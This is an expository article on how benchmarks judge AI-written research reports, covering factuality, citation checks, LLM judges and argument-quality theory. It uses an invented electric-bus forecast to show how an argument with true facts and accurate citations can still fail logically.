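# Judging the logic of AI-written analytical reports: what report benchmarks measure and what they miss

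## What it means for a report's argument to hold

A deep research system is an AI system that searches many sources over several steps and writes a long report with citations. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Researchers compare these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Most report benchmarks score whether individual statements are true, whether the citations are right, how much of the topic the report covers and how well it reads.

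Logical quality is a separate property, the extent to which a report's parts are consistent with each other and its conclusions follow from the support it states. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluation largely overlooks it. The paper points out that a report can cite accurate statistics in good prose and still leave readers unable to work out how the statistics lead to the conclusion. The concepts for describing this kind of failure come mostly from argumentation theory, the study of how people justify claims in ordinary language, and are decades older than the AI systems researchers now apply them to.

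### Deep research systems and their users

OpenAI released its deep research system in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the system takes 5 to 30 minutes to answer a user's question with a report that draws on hundreds of online sources. Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer similar products. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) divides the work of such a system into four parts: splitting the question into smaller queries, running searches, keeping a working record of the findings, and writing an answer that attributes its content to sources. Designs differ, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds them converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

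Most problems with a report's logic arise in the last step, from evidence to conclusion. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deep search, where the task is to find a fact that is hard to locate, from deep research, where the main difficulty is reconciling sources and combining them in a logically consistent way. It sets three goals for a report: grounding in the sources, consistency across them, and completeness for the task. None of these goals is specific to that last step.

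OpenAI built its system for people in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for shoppers choosing a car or a refrigerator. Google's *Deep Research Max*, the announcement of a later system, lists finance, life sciences and market research, and presents the reports as a possible first step in longer automated workflows. In such a workflow, a bad conclusion may pass into the next program before anyone has evaluated it. Economists also use AI heavily, and Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that AI tools can now do much of the profession's work. Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, concludes from investment research that trustworthy analysis must let readers trace its sources and see its gaps.

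When OpenAI launched its system, it warned that the system sometimes made incorrect inferences and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so we can't use the warning to judge how often these faults occur now. But a reader can check every fact and citation in a report and still miss both.

### Six properties that can come apart

Suppose a town council asks whether to close its library on Mondays. The table defines six properties of a report on that question and illustrates each with a short passage that has that property but lacks most of the others.

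| Property | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Are the single statements true? | "Forty people visited last Monday. The mayor owns a dog." Both sentences are true, but neither has a source and together they settle nothing. |
| Citation support | Does the cited source contain what the statement attributes to it? | A visitor count that matches the cited newspaper exactly, where the newspaper printed the wrong number. |
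| Coverage | How much of the expected content is present? | Headings for visitors, wages, heating and staff opinion, with made-up figures under each. |
| Fluency | Is the language correct and easy to read? | "In light of these developments, Monday closing is the natural way forward", after a paragraph that describes no developments. |
| Internal consistency | Can all the statements be true together? | "The library stands on the moon. Nobody visits it on Mondays." |
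| Logical quality | Do the parts fit together, and do the conclusions follow from the stated support? | "Every library on the moon closes on Mondays. Ours is on the moon. So ours closes on Mondays." |

Factuality and logical quality are not wholly independent. Internal consistency is part of logical quality, and a report whose statements are all true cannot contradict itself. In practice, this is of limited help because a fact-checker can test only claims about what has already happened. A report about the future can contradict itself without containing a sentence that a checker could yet mark as false.

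A report that scores well on one property may still do poorly on another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, notes that a report can score well when compared with a reference text even if nobody can verify its individual citations.

Fluency and logic are the easiest pair to confuse, since the same small words serve both. "Therefore", "as a result" and "this means that" make a transition smooth. They also announce an inference, whether or not the text contains one. Compare two passages:

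- "The city has opened a new bus depot. As a result, delays will fall."
- "The depot has 30 chargers. Each can charge two buses a night. Sixty buses can leave full in the morning."

The first passage has a connective but doesn't explain how a depot affects delays. The second has no connective, yet its last sentence follows from the two before it. A simple test is to delete the linking words and see whether a reason remains. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their benchmark, where adjacent passages should advance the argument step by step instead of by rhetorical jumps. They observe that earlier metrics score only the smoothness of transitions.

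### The bus report

The example below is invented. All four sentences of evidence in its first paragraph are true, and each cites a source that contains the same information.

> *Will the country's electric bus sales double by 2028?* Sales were 10,000 in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025. The state is funding charging stations. Battery prices fell 10%. Operators renew their buses every twelve years. Sales will therefore reach 24,000 in 2028.
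>
> *From a later paragraph:* The renewal cycle will hold growth to 15% a year.

It reads well enough and touches on most of what a reader would expect: past sales, public policy, costs and buyers' habits. Its first problem is the arithmetic. To go from 12,000 in 2025 to 24,000 in 2028, sales must double in three years. If g is the yearly growth rate, then 12,000 × (1 + g)³ = 24,000, so 1 + g is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, which means sales must grow by about 26% a year.

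The only growth rate in the evidence is lower than the forecast requires. Sales rose from 10,000 to 12,000 buses in one year, an increase of 20%. Three more years at that rate would give 12,000 × 1.2³ = 20,736 buses, which is 3,264 short of the forecast. A single year's growth is also weak evidence of a trend.

The later paragraph also contradicts the first passage. If growth cannot exceed 15% a year, sales in 2028 can be at most 12,000 × 1.15³, or about 18,250, which is well short of 24,000. A reader who plans a factory using the first passage will build for nearly a third more buses than a reader who uses the later one.

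The 15% figure also lacks support. A twelve-year cycle means that about 8% of the fleet is due for replacement each year. The effect on the growth of electric sales depends on the size of the fleet and on how many operators switch from diesel when they replace a bus, and the text gives neither number.

State money for charging stations and cheaper batteries look like the strongest reasons for optimism. Both might well lead operators to buy more electric buses, but the text doesn't explain how, or by how much. For growth to be 26% a year instead of 20%, they would together have to add about six percentage points in each of the three years. The forecast is also stated without a "probably", a range or any condition under which it would fail.

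Even the question is ambiguous, because it doesn't include a base year for the doubling of sales. The forecast of 24,000 implies 2025. If the base year were 2024, doubling would mean 20,000, and steady growth of 20% would just exceed that.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so sales may still reach 24,000 for reasons the text never mentions. But the 2028 figures do not exist yet, so a decision about buses or batteries has to rest on the argument, which gives the reader no reason to believe the forecast.

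### Toulmin's model of argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published the best-known scheme for analyzing such arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). According to *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009), Toulmin wanted to refute the idea that every significant argument fits the patterns of formal logic. He divided an argument into six elements, rather than formal logic's premises and conclusion, and derived them from the questions a doubtful listener could ask.

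Toulmin's standard example is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. The grounds, which Toulmin first called data, are the evidence for the claim, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. A listener may accept this and still ask why it supports the claim. The warrant gives the reason, which is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the warrant holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier to limit how strongly it holds, so Harry is *presumably* a British subject. A rebuttal names the exceptions, and backing shows why anyone should trust the warrant.

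| Element | Harry | The bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Sales will reach 24,000 in 2028 |
| Grounds | He was born in Bermuda | Past sales, charging funds, cheaper batteries, the twelve-year cycle |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | None |
| Backing | The nationality laws | None |
| Qualifier | Presumably | None |
| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were aliens or he became an American | The 15% limit, which comes later and leaves the forecast unchanged |

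The bus report has plenty of grounds, and adding more would not help. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) reads Toulmin's warrant as a general rule that permits a step from one kind of evidence to one kind of claim. Textbooks often treat it instead as another premise, perhaps a hidden one. On Hitchcock's reading, a fifth true fact about buses would give the reader another starting point but would not make the step to 24,000 any better justified.

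Hitchcock adds that an argument rarely has only one possible missing warrant. Several rules could license the same step, so a critic asks whether any of them is well established. For the bus report, one candidate is that last year's growth rate will generally continue, which gives 20,736. Another is that public money for charging stations generally raises sales, which supports an increase but doesn't indicate how large it will be. The forecast would follow only from a rule that ties this much funding and this fall in prices to six extra points of growth. That rule would need backing, such as sales records from countries that had already tried the same policy.

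Van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger doubted in 1984 that the scheme was usable, because critics often cannot tell in practice which statement is the ground and which is the warrant. Hitchcock tested this on 50 arguments drawn at random from English-language books in a university library, and in 49 of them he could single out a warrant without difficulty. His result answers their objection, but it does not show that two critics would find the same warrant, which matters a good deal when several people or programs have to score the same report.

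Toulmin also held that standards for good arguments vary by field. A system of classification backs the claim that whales are mammals, statutes back the claim that Bermudans are British, and statistics about religious belief back the claim that Saudi Arabians are Muslims. A scoring scheme for reports on every subject therefore cannot specify in advance what kind of backing is acceptable.

The model makes it possible to rewrite the forecast from the same evidence: "If growth stays near the 20% of 2025, sales will probably reach about 20,700 in 2028, less than double their 2025 level. If the renewal cycle limits growth to 15%, sales will be closer to 18,250." The warrant is still weak because it rests on one year, but it is now explicit. The claim also has a qualifier, and the 15% limit no longer contradicts the forecast because it is stated as a condition. The rewrite changes the answer to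 the question from yes to no.

### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Toulmin's model names the parts of an argument but doesn't grade them. To grade arguments, researchers in language processing mostly turn to *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed the field's theories and merged them into 15 dimensions. One is overall quality, which has three main dimensions below it. Effectiveness is success in persuading the audience, reasonableness is how much an argument contributes to resolving an issue, and cogency is the logical dimension.

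An argument is cogent if it meets three conditions:

- Its premises are *acceptable*, meaning that each is rationally worthy of belief.
- Its premises are *relevant*, meaning that each contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion.
- Its premises are *sufficient*, meaning that together they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

The bus report easily passes the first test. It does fairly well on the second, since sales history, charging and battery prices all plausibly bear on future sales, but it fails the third. The moon library in the earlier table fails the first test instead, because its conclusion follows strictly from premises that nobody should accept. Cogency therefore requires more than logical quality as defined here, which takes the stated support as given and treats its truth as a matter of factuality.

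This scheme places clarity and arrangement, its nearest equivalents of fluency, under effectiveness. Another dimension, global sufficiency, covers whether an author rebuts the objections a reader could anticipate. The bus report includes the strongest objection to its own forecast but never rebuts it.

Wachsmuth and colleagues then had three annotators score 320 short texts from online debate portals on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three annotators agreed that 304 of the texts contained an argument. By majority score, 172 of these got the lowest mark for sufficiency and only 13 got the highest. In comparison, 124 got the highest mark for relevance, and only 42 got the lowest for clarity. So people often wrote clearly and to the point without giving enough support for their conclusion. The correlation with sufficiency was 0.37 for clarity and 0.84 for cogency, where 1 is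 a perfect correlation. These texts were written by people and are far shorter than a research report, so the proportions may not hold for AI systems. But the scores show that readers can tell clear writing from adequate support when asked to rate each separately.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) restates these definitions almost unchanged, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) turns them into instructions for language models that compare arguments.

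### Rubrics, judges and agreement

To score reports on ideas like these, a benchmark usually needs a rubric, a written list of criteria. What the score can detect depends on how each criterion is worded. The bus report passes on "Does the report discuss charging infrastructure?", which tests coverage, but fails on "Does the report explain how funding for charging stations would raise sales, and by how much?", which tests the warrant. Some benchmarks apply one fixed rubric to every report, which keeps the scores comparable. Zhao and colleagues instead generate criteria for each question under eight general dimensions, arguing that how much evidence is enough depends on what the user asked.

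Human experts are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks give the rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. In pointwise judging, the judge gives one report a mark, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two reports on the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ocampo and colleagues prefer the pairwise method because choosing between two texts is easier and more consistent than marking on an absolute scale.

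The Bradley–Terry model turns many pairwise choices into a ranking. It assigns each text a strength γ such that text i beats text j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). A text of strength 3 should beat a text of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Because the strengths are only relative, one of two reports still wins when both lack a warrant, and the ranking doesn't show that neither argument holds.

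Whichever method a benchmark uses, its designers have to show that the judge agrees with human experts. Simple percentages mislead here, because two raters who guess will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read 100 reports and mark each argument as holding or not holding. Both mark 40 as holding and both mark 30 as not holding, so they agree on 70%. In total, the first rater marked 50 arguments as holding and the second marked 60. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would be expected to agree on "holding" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and on "not holding" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, for a total of 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

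Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every report gets the same verdict. If two raters each approve 90 reports out of 100 and agree on 84, their raw agreement is higher than before, but chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.18, about 0.11. A judge that approves almost everything can match the experts on most reports and still miss most of the broken arguments.

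The best of the 12 models that Ocampo and colleagues tested reached a kappa of 0.493 with human choices between short arguments, which they call moderate. Only one crowdworker labelled each pair in that dataset, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have matched the first. When several people annotate the same arguments, they often disagree about logic too. Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but suits graded scores. It also puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. The two annotators who agreed most reached 0.44 on cogency. In a trial round with seven annotators and simpler guidelines, no dimension got above 0.22.

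## HelloBench: checklists for long writing

HelloBench dates from September 2024, five months before OpenAI released its deep research system. At that time, researchers still doubted that a language model could write a good long text at all. *HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on 647 writing tasks that called for long answers. It matters for reports mainly because of its scoring method, in which a language model works through a checklist and the answers add up to one number.

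The tasks follow Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that ranks thinking skills from simple to demanding: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. Que and colleagues matched each of five levels to a type of writing and left "evaluate" to the judge that scores the results.

| Level | Task | Samples | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Answering open-ended questions | 200 | Quora, a question-and-answer site |
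| Understand | Summarizing long documents | 100 | Public datasets |
| Apply | Fulfilling requests to a chatbot | 147 | Logs of real conversations |
| Analyze | Continuing, imitating or restyling a story | 77 | Reddit |
| Create | Writing essays, articles, stories and screenplays from a prompt | 123 | Newspapers, forums and writing sites |

These tasks divide into 38 subcategories, each with its own checklist or a shared one. The tasks fit their levels only loosely. The "Analyze" level consists entirely of fiction, though its name suggests weighing evidence.

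### How HelloEval calculates a score

The scoring method, HelloEval, has four steps:

1. **Writing the questions.** The researchers collected criteria from earlier work and from five experts, and ten annotators voted on them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, expanded the winners into yes-or-no questions, usually four to six per subcategory.
2. **Collecting human scores.** Five university students read responses from four models. They graded each question on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, so "yes-or-no" is a loose description, and then gave the whole response a score from 0 to 10.
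3. **Fitting the weights.** A linear regression finds the weights with which the question grades best predict the students' overall scores.
4. **Scoring new texts.** GPT-4o reads a response, grades every question on the same five-step scale and gives a reason for each grade. The weights turn the grades into a total.

The formula is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ is the grade on the first question, w₁ is its weight, and n is the number of questions.

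Suppose a checklist has four questions, on coverage, logic, detail and readability, and the regression gives them weights of 2.4, 1.6, 2 and 2. (These numbers are invented.) The weights add up to 8, and HelloEval rescales them to add up to 100, which makes them 30, 20, 25 and 25. If GPT-4o grades a text 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the four questions, the total is 30 + 10 + 18.75 + 25 = 83.75.

Que and colleagues treat a grade of 0.75 as acceptable and rescale the total so that 0.75 becomes zero. They subtract 0.75 from the total, expressed as a fraction, and multiply by 4, which here gives (0.8375 − 0.75) × 4 = 0.35, or 35 points. Rescaled scores run from −300 to 100, and any positive score counts as acceptable.

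If the grade for logic falls to 0 while the other three are perfect, the total is 80, or 20 points on the stretched scale, and the text still passes. In a weighted sum, good marks elsewhere can make up for an argument that fails completely.

The weights also depend on what the students noticed. If a broken argument did not lower their overall scores, the regression would give even a well-worded question about logic little weight. The guidelines told the students to base the overall score partly on their own checklist grades, so those instructions account for some of the fit between the two.

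### Results from 2024

Most models wrote around 1,000 words when given no word target. Que and colleagues asked nine of them for essays, articles and stories of at least 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 words. Only three averaged more than 4,000 words at any target: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models whose developers had trained them to write at length. GPT-4o wrote 1,368 words on average when the target was 16,000, and its score fell from 48 to −137. Longer writing also brought repetition. One of the two models trained for length used the same sentence three or more times in over 43% of its responses to the writing prompts.

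These results are out of date. Several generations of models have come out since, so the figures can't tell us how current ones perform.

The test of the scoring method, HelloEval, is less dated. Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are. The correlation with human ratings was 0.32 for HelloEval, 0.26 for a plain average of the checklist grades, and 0.08 when GPT-4o gave each text a single mark from 0 to 10. So most of the gain came from splitting the judgment into questions, and the fitted weights added little. Que and colleagues call the result "still quite low". They measured it only on summaries, so it doesn't show how well HelloEval matches human opinion of an argument.

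In another check, three people reviewed 200 of GPT-4o's gradings, along with the reasons it gave, and on average found 93% of the gradings reasonable. This test is lenient, because a reviewer who reads a plausible reason may accept it without searching the text for something GPT-4o missed.

### The questions that touch on logic

One subcategory, argumentative writing, has 23 samples on topics such as whether sporting events should be free. The prompt requires at least three supporting arguments, credible evidence and a rebuttal of at least one counterargument. The published weights are below, in the order of the questions.

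| Checklist question, shortened | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the essay address its thesis, give substantial evidence, end convincingly and maintain "rigorous logical coherence and alignment of viewpoints"? | 18.3 |
| 2. Is it so persuasive that you are "unable to find any points to refute"? | 24.5 |
| 3. Is it long and detailed, with comprehensive evidence for each argument? | 20.5 |
| 4. Does it meet all the requirements in the prompt? | 14.6 |
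| 5. Is it flawless? | 22.2 |

Suppose someone stretched the bus report to full essay length without changing its argument. On question 1, GPT-4o should notice the contradiction between 24,000 buses and a growth limit of 15%. But the question also covers evidence and a convincing ending, and GPT-4o gives one grade for all three. A grade of 0.75 means that a text meets most requirements and has only minor weaknesses. A judge could easily give that grade to a report with four true facts and a confident forecast.

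Whether the bus report passes question 2 depends on whether the reader checks the arithmetic. A minute with a calculator is enough to refute the forecast, but a reader who skips this may find nothing to object to. Question 4 is more reliable here. The prompt asks for a refuted counterargument, and a judge can see without checking any calculation that the report leaves the 15% limit unanswered.

If GPT-4o graded all five questions at 0.75, the total would be 75. If it found the faults and lowered questions 1, 2 and 5 to 0.25, the total would fall to 42.5. A broken argument can therefore lower the score a lot, but only if GPT-4o happens to look for the faults. It can give a high grade without identifying which evidence supports which conclusion, or why. It has to give a reason, but saying that the essay is coherent and well supported would be enough.

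The chat tasks include seven samples of report writing. Their checklist covers following instructions, length, clarity, factual accuracy and freedom from flaws, but not the report's conclusions. The only question specific to reports is whether the text looks human-written. If the weights again follow the order of the questions, looking human-written is worth about 30 points out of 100 and factual accuracy about 7.

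Two other chat checklists come closer to tracing an inference:

- For data analysis, with three samples, one question is whether the data clearly support all interpretations. The bus report should fail it, since its sales figures fall short of its forecast. To answer properly, a judge has to work from the figures to the forecast.
- For science problems, with 13 samples, one question is whether all the reasoning steps and calculations "mentioned in the response" are correct and clear. The bus report mentions no steps between its evidence and its forecast, so it contains no wrong ones. A missing warrant could pass.

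### HoWToBench: logic as a separate score

By April 2026, writing benchmarks had made logic a separate criterion. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,302 writing tasks in Chinese, in genres ranging from fiction and poetry to argumentative essays, contracts and reports. In each task, a model fills gaps in an existing text, writes from an outline, or starts from little more than a topic.

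For essays, the criteria include "Logic and Evidence", under which a judge considers whether the argument is coherent and whether the author supports the central claim with strong evidence and interprets it persuasively. For argumentative writing, the judge also considers whether the reasoning is rigorous and builds step by step. These criteria are clearer than HelloBench's first question, which mixes logic with many other qualities. But a judge can still apply them from a general impression, and Feng and colleagues use them only in a comparison method.

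The Tree-of-Writing method divides a score into content, format and overall impression, and subdivides the first two. One content score covers argument and logic, and its description includes a warning against "abrupt or forced causal connections". The bus report's "therefore" is exactly such a connection. The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 by comparing the text with a human-written one on the same task, and a mark of 5 to 7 means the two are about equally good. If the human author also skipped a step, the bus report could still get a middling mark.

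A language model also sets the weight of each content score, separately for every task. In most genres, the weight for logic varied considerably. If it were 0.3 for one essay and 0.1 for another, a fault that lowered the logic score by five points would lower the overall content score by 1.5 points in the first essay and 0.5 in the second.

Tree-of-Writing's correlation of 0.93 with human ratings is not comparable to HelloEval's 0.32, because Feng and colleagues calculated it from the average scores of nine models. A method can rank nine models well and still misjudge many individual texts. When the researchers compared scores text by text, GPT-4o, one of five judge models, agreed very poorly with the human ratings.

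They also tested whether damage to a text lowers its score. In 50 texts, they deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences, repeated up to three paragraphs, or converted the text to another genre. Tree-of-Writing gave the original texts an average score of 5.41, and each kind of damage lowered that average by between 0.30 and 0.97 points. A judge that chose its own criteria did worse, and scored texts 0.82 points higher after they were converted into poems.

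None of these changes breaks an inference, such as by replacing a conclusion with one the evidence doesn't support, so the experiment can't show whether the logic score would fall if one did. Deletion can even improve an argument. Cutting the bus report's later paragraph would remove the contradiction, but a method that penalizes missing text might well lower the score.

### From support to proposal

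Checklists start from an idea of what good writing should contain. Another approach is to compare how people and models arrange an argument. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) does this with opinion essays on public debates. It compares 1,039 human essays from the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from *Boston Review* with essays that five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote on the same questions.

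A Gemini model then labeled each paragraph by its role in the argument, such as thesis, support, rebuttal, concession, implication or proposal. A supporting paragraph gives reasons, examples or a diagnosis of the problem, and a proposal recommends a course of action. The table shows how often each of two roles came right after a supporting paragraph when the models had received only the debate question.

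| After a supporting paragraph | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*: more support | 50.5% | 36.0% |
| *New York Times*: a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% |
| *Boston Review*: more support | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| *Boston Review*: a proposal | 7.2% | 17.7% |

In both collections, the models moved from support straight to a proposal more than twice as often as people did. The bus report follows the same pattern on a smaller scale, going straight from four facts to a forecast.

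Moving quickly to a proposal isn't necessarily a logical fault. One paragraph of support may be enough, and the reason connecting it to the proposal may appear in either paragraph. A human author may add three more paragraphs of evidence and never give that reason. Kim and colleagues note that they measured the variety of the arguments, not their quality.

The labels are also uncertain. On 83 paragraphs, the kappa between the Gemini model's role labels and the labels two of the researchers agreed on was only 0.44. The two researchers' kappa with each other was 0.49 before they settled their differences. Random labeling errors would tend to shrink a difference between people and models, so they probably don't explain this one. But the Gemini model may identify a proposal more often when the wording makes it explicit, which could inflate the figure for one group.

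Kim and colleagues tested what common writing metrics reward by scoring 550 pairs of essays, in which a person and a model defended an equivalent main argument. They used six evaluators: two reward models, which learn from human preferences to score text; two LLM judges for general quality; an LLM judge that used the 15 dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues; and a reward model for creative writing.

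Five of the six evaluators clearly favored the models' essays, while the creative-writing model showed no significant preference. Both general reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate, and the two general judges did so in about 89%. The judge for argument quality preferred it in 96% of debates, even though its dimensions include whether the premises are sufficient. When this judge saw only the main claims, the figure fell to 63%. Its preference therefore depends partly on how the models develop an argument, but the reason could be clear wording or tidy structure as easily as better reasoning.

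So these metrics do not give model essays as a group lower scores for moving sooner to a proposal. It is unknown whether moving sooner affects any of the scores, because the essays in each pair also differ in style, examples and tone. To find out, researchers would need to score two versions of the same essay that differ only in whether the author explains how the evidence leads to the proposal.

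## ReportBench: checking references and statements one by one

HelloBench relies on a judge's opinion of a whole text. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which a team at the Chinese technology company ByteDance released in August 2025, breaks the judgment into hundreds of small questions, such as whether a cited page supports a particular sentence. The team divides the quality of a report into writing quality and content. They leave writing quality to future work because judgments of style are subjective, and they define content as good references plus true statements. Neither part explicitly covers whether a conclusion follows from its evidence.

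### Tasks written backwards from surveys

A survey paper reviews the research on one topic, and its reference list shows what experts thought worth citing. Li and colleagues use such papers as model answers. They searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for surveys posted since 2020 that a journal or conference had accepted. They then used GPT-4o to remove papers whose titles made them look like literature surveys when they were not, a common problem in astronomy. From each of the remaining 678 papers, they extracted the references cited in the main text.

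A language model then worked backwards. It read each survey and wrote a request to which that survey would be the ideal answer, at one of three levels of detail:

- A *sentence-level* prompt names the field, such as ways of representing radar data in autonomous driving.
- A *paragraph-level* prompt adds the main subtopics and methods.
- A *detail-rich* prompt also lists specific questions and may add restrictions, such as using only English papers from leading conferences.

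Every prompt includes a cutoff date that matches the survey's last update, so that a system searches the same literature as the survey's authors. Some systems ignored the date and found the original survey, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it. The final set has 100 papers, balanced across ten fields of application, with one prompt per paper.

Most of these tasks require an account of existing research. A system can complete many of them without predicting or recommending anything, so it has fewer chances to make the bus report's mistake than it would when writing a market forecast.

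### The three checks

**References.** A language model opens every page the report links to, decides whether it is a scholarly article and extracts the title. Precision is the share of the report's references that appear in the survey's reference list. Recall is the share of the survey's references that the report cites.

**Cited statements.** GPT-4o extracts each sentence that has a citation and pairs it with the cited page. It then searches the page for a supporting passage and outputs true if the passage supports the sentence, or false if it doesn't. The match rate is the share of true outputs.

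**Uncited statements.** GPT-4o lists the factual claims that have no citation, leaving out common knowledge, vague statements and "opinions, analysis, or subjective interpretations". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with web access, then judge each claim three times each. Factual accuracy is the share of claims judged true in a majority of the six votes.

The main advantage of this design is that a person can look up which sentence failed and why, whereas a single grade for the whole text would hide individual errors. In one report, OpenAI's system credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al.", but nobody of that name wrote the cited paper. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a claim about counting bus passengers with a link to a page that doesn't exist.

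The check on cited statements is weak when a sentence cites several sources, because GPT-4o compares the whole sentence with each page separately. Suppose the bus report had cited one page for the 10,000 sales in 2024 and another for the 12,000 in 2025. Neither page alone would support the full sentence, so a strict judge would record two failures for a correct statement. The check can therefore penalize a report for combining sources, which is the main purpose of a deep research system.

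ReportBench also assumes that whatever a cited source says is correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that ReportBench compares cited content with the actual sources, but finds that no benchmark audits the whole chain from a claim, through its citation and the relevant passage, to the reliability of the source. *DEER* (2025), a later benchmark, classes ReportBench as a test of partial abilities because ReportBench mainly covers the choice of literature and whether citations support the content.

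### Results from July 2025

Li and colleagues tested two deep research systems and four ordinary models, which they gave search tools and a limit of five tool calls per task.

| System | References per report | Precision | Recall | Cited statements that match | Uncited statements judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.89 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 78.87% | 95.83% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.42 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 72.94% | 92.21% |
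| OpenAI o3 | 12.26 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31.43% | 82.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.27 | 0.269 | 0.010 | 59.24% | 96.08% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.47 | 0.237 | 0.012 | 44.88% | 98.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.74 | 0.337 | 0.021 | 73.67% | 92.64% |

The figures 32.42 and 9.89 are numbers of references, although the paper's text at one point describes them as numbers of cited statements. Reports from Gemini's system averaged 96.2 cited statements, and those from OpenAI's averaged 88.2. OpenAI's match rate was 78.87%, so roughly 19 of the 88 cited statements in an average report lacked support in their source.

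Recall is very low because the surveys cite 153 papers on average. Even if all of OpenAI's 9.89 references had been in the survey's list, recall would have been only about 6% (9.89 / 153). Gemini's system could have reached 21%, but most of its extra references were not in the list. ReportBench treats recall as a secondary signal because many of a survey's references support the same or overlapping statements.

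Gemini 2.5 Flash got the best score for uncited statements, but it was also one of the two judges. A model that checks its own claims may repeat its mistakes, although searching the web should reduce this. Gemini's deep research system scored below OpenAI's, so there is no obvious bias toward Gemini models. However, the paper doesn't report how well the six votes agree with human fact-checkers.

These systems are now old, but recall is still low. Weiss, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lacuna*, ran four other research agents on 25 of the benchmark's machine-learning tasks and got precision between 0.055 and 0.339 and recall between 0.004 and 0.028. They also had the reports scored for quality out of 10. The agent with the lowest precision, LangChain's Open Deep Research, scored 7.42, while GPT-Researcher scored 5.24 with a precision of 0.290. So how well a report matches an expert's reference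 list is a poor guide to its quality score.

### Atomic facts

The idea of scoring a text piece by piece is older than deep research systems. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is a simple fraction:

FActScore = atomic facts that the knowledge source supports / all atomic facts in the text

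They had good reason to check individual facts rather than whole sentences, since ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. They tested the method on short biographies, using Wikipedia as the knowledge source, and ChatGPT scored 58%. SAFE, a method from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with repeated Google searches.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for a fact like a person's date of birth. Min and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit nuanced or debatable claims, and they exclude coherence from what it measures. ReportBench uses whole sentences instead of atomic facts, but it still checks each one separately and averages the results.

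Judging single statements is also harder in a research report than in a biography. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE and three similar checkers on sentences from deep research reports. The checkers correctly judged whether the literature supported a sentence only 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. Doctoral students checking reports in their own specialties did little better, scoring 60.8% on a hidden set of claims whose answers the researchers knew. The best new verifier, which reads whole documents instead of search snippets, reached 87.2% on the benchmark.

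Excluding the errors the researchers planted, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. This isn't the error rate of a typical report, because the researchers deliberately favored important and doubtful claims when they chose the sample.

### Why separate verdicts cannot test an inference

Suppose a report contains the statements s₁ to sₙ, and a checker gives each a value v(s) of 1 if outside sources support it and 0 if they don't. The score is

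(v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ)) / n

Each value depends only on one statement and the outside sources, so the formula doesn't measure whether a conclusion follows from the other statements. If someone replaced the bus report's forecast with the true statement "Therefore the capital lies on a river", every statement in the report would be true and the score would be perfect. Even a checker that never made a mistake would return the same values.

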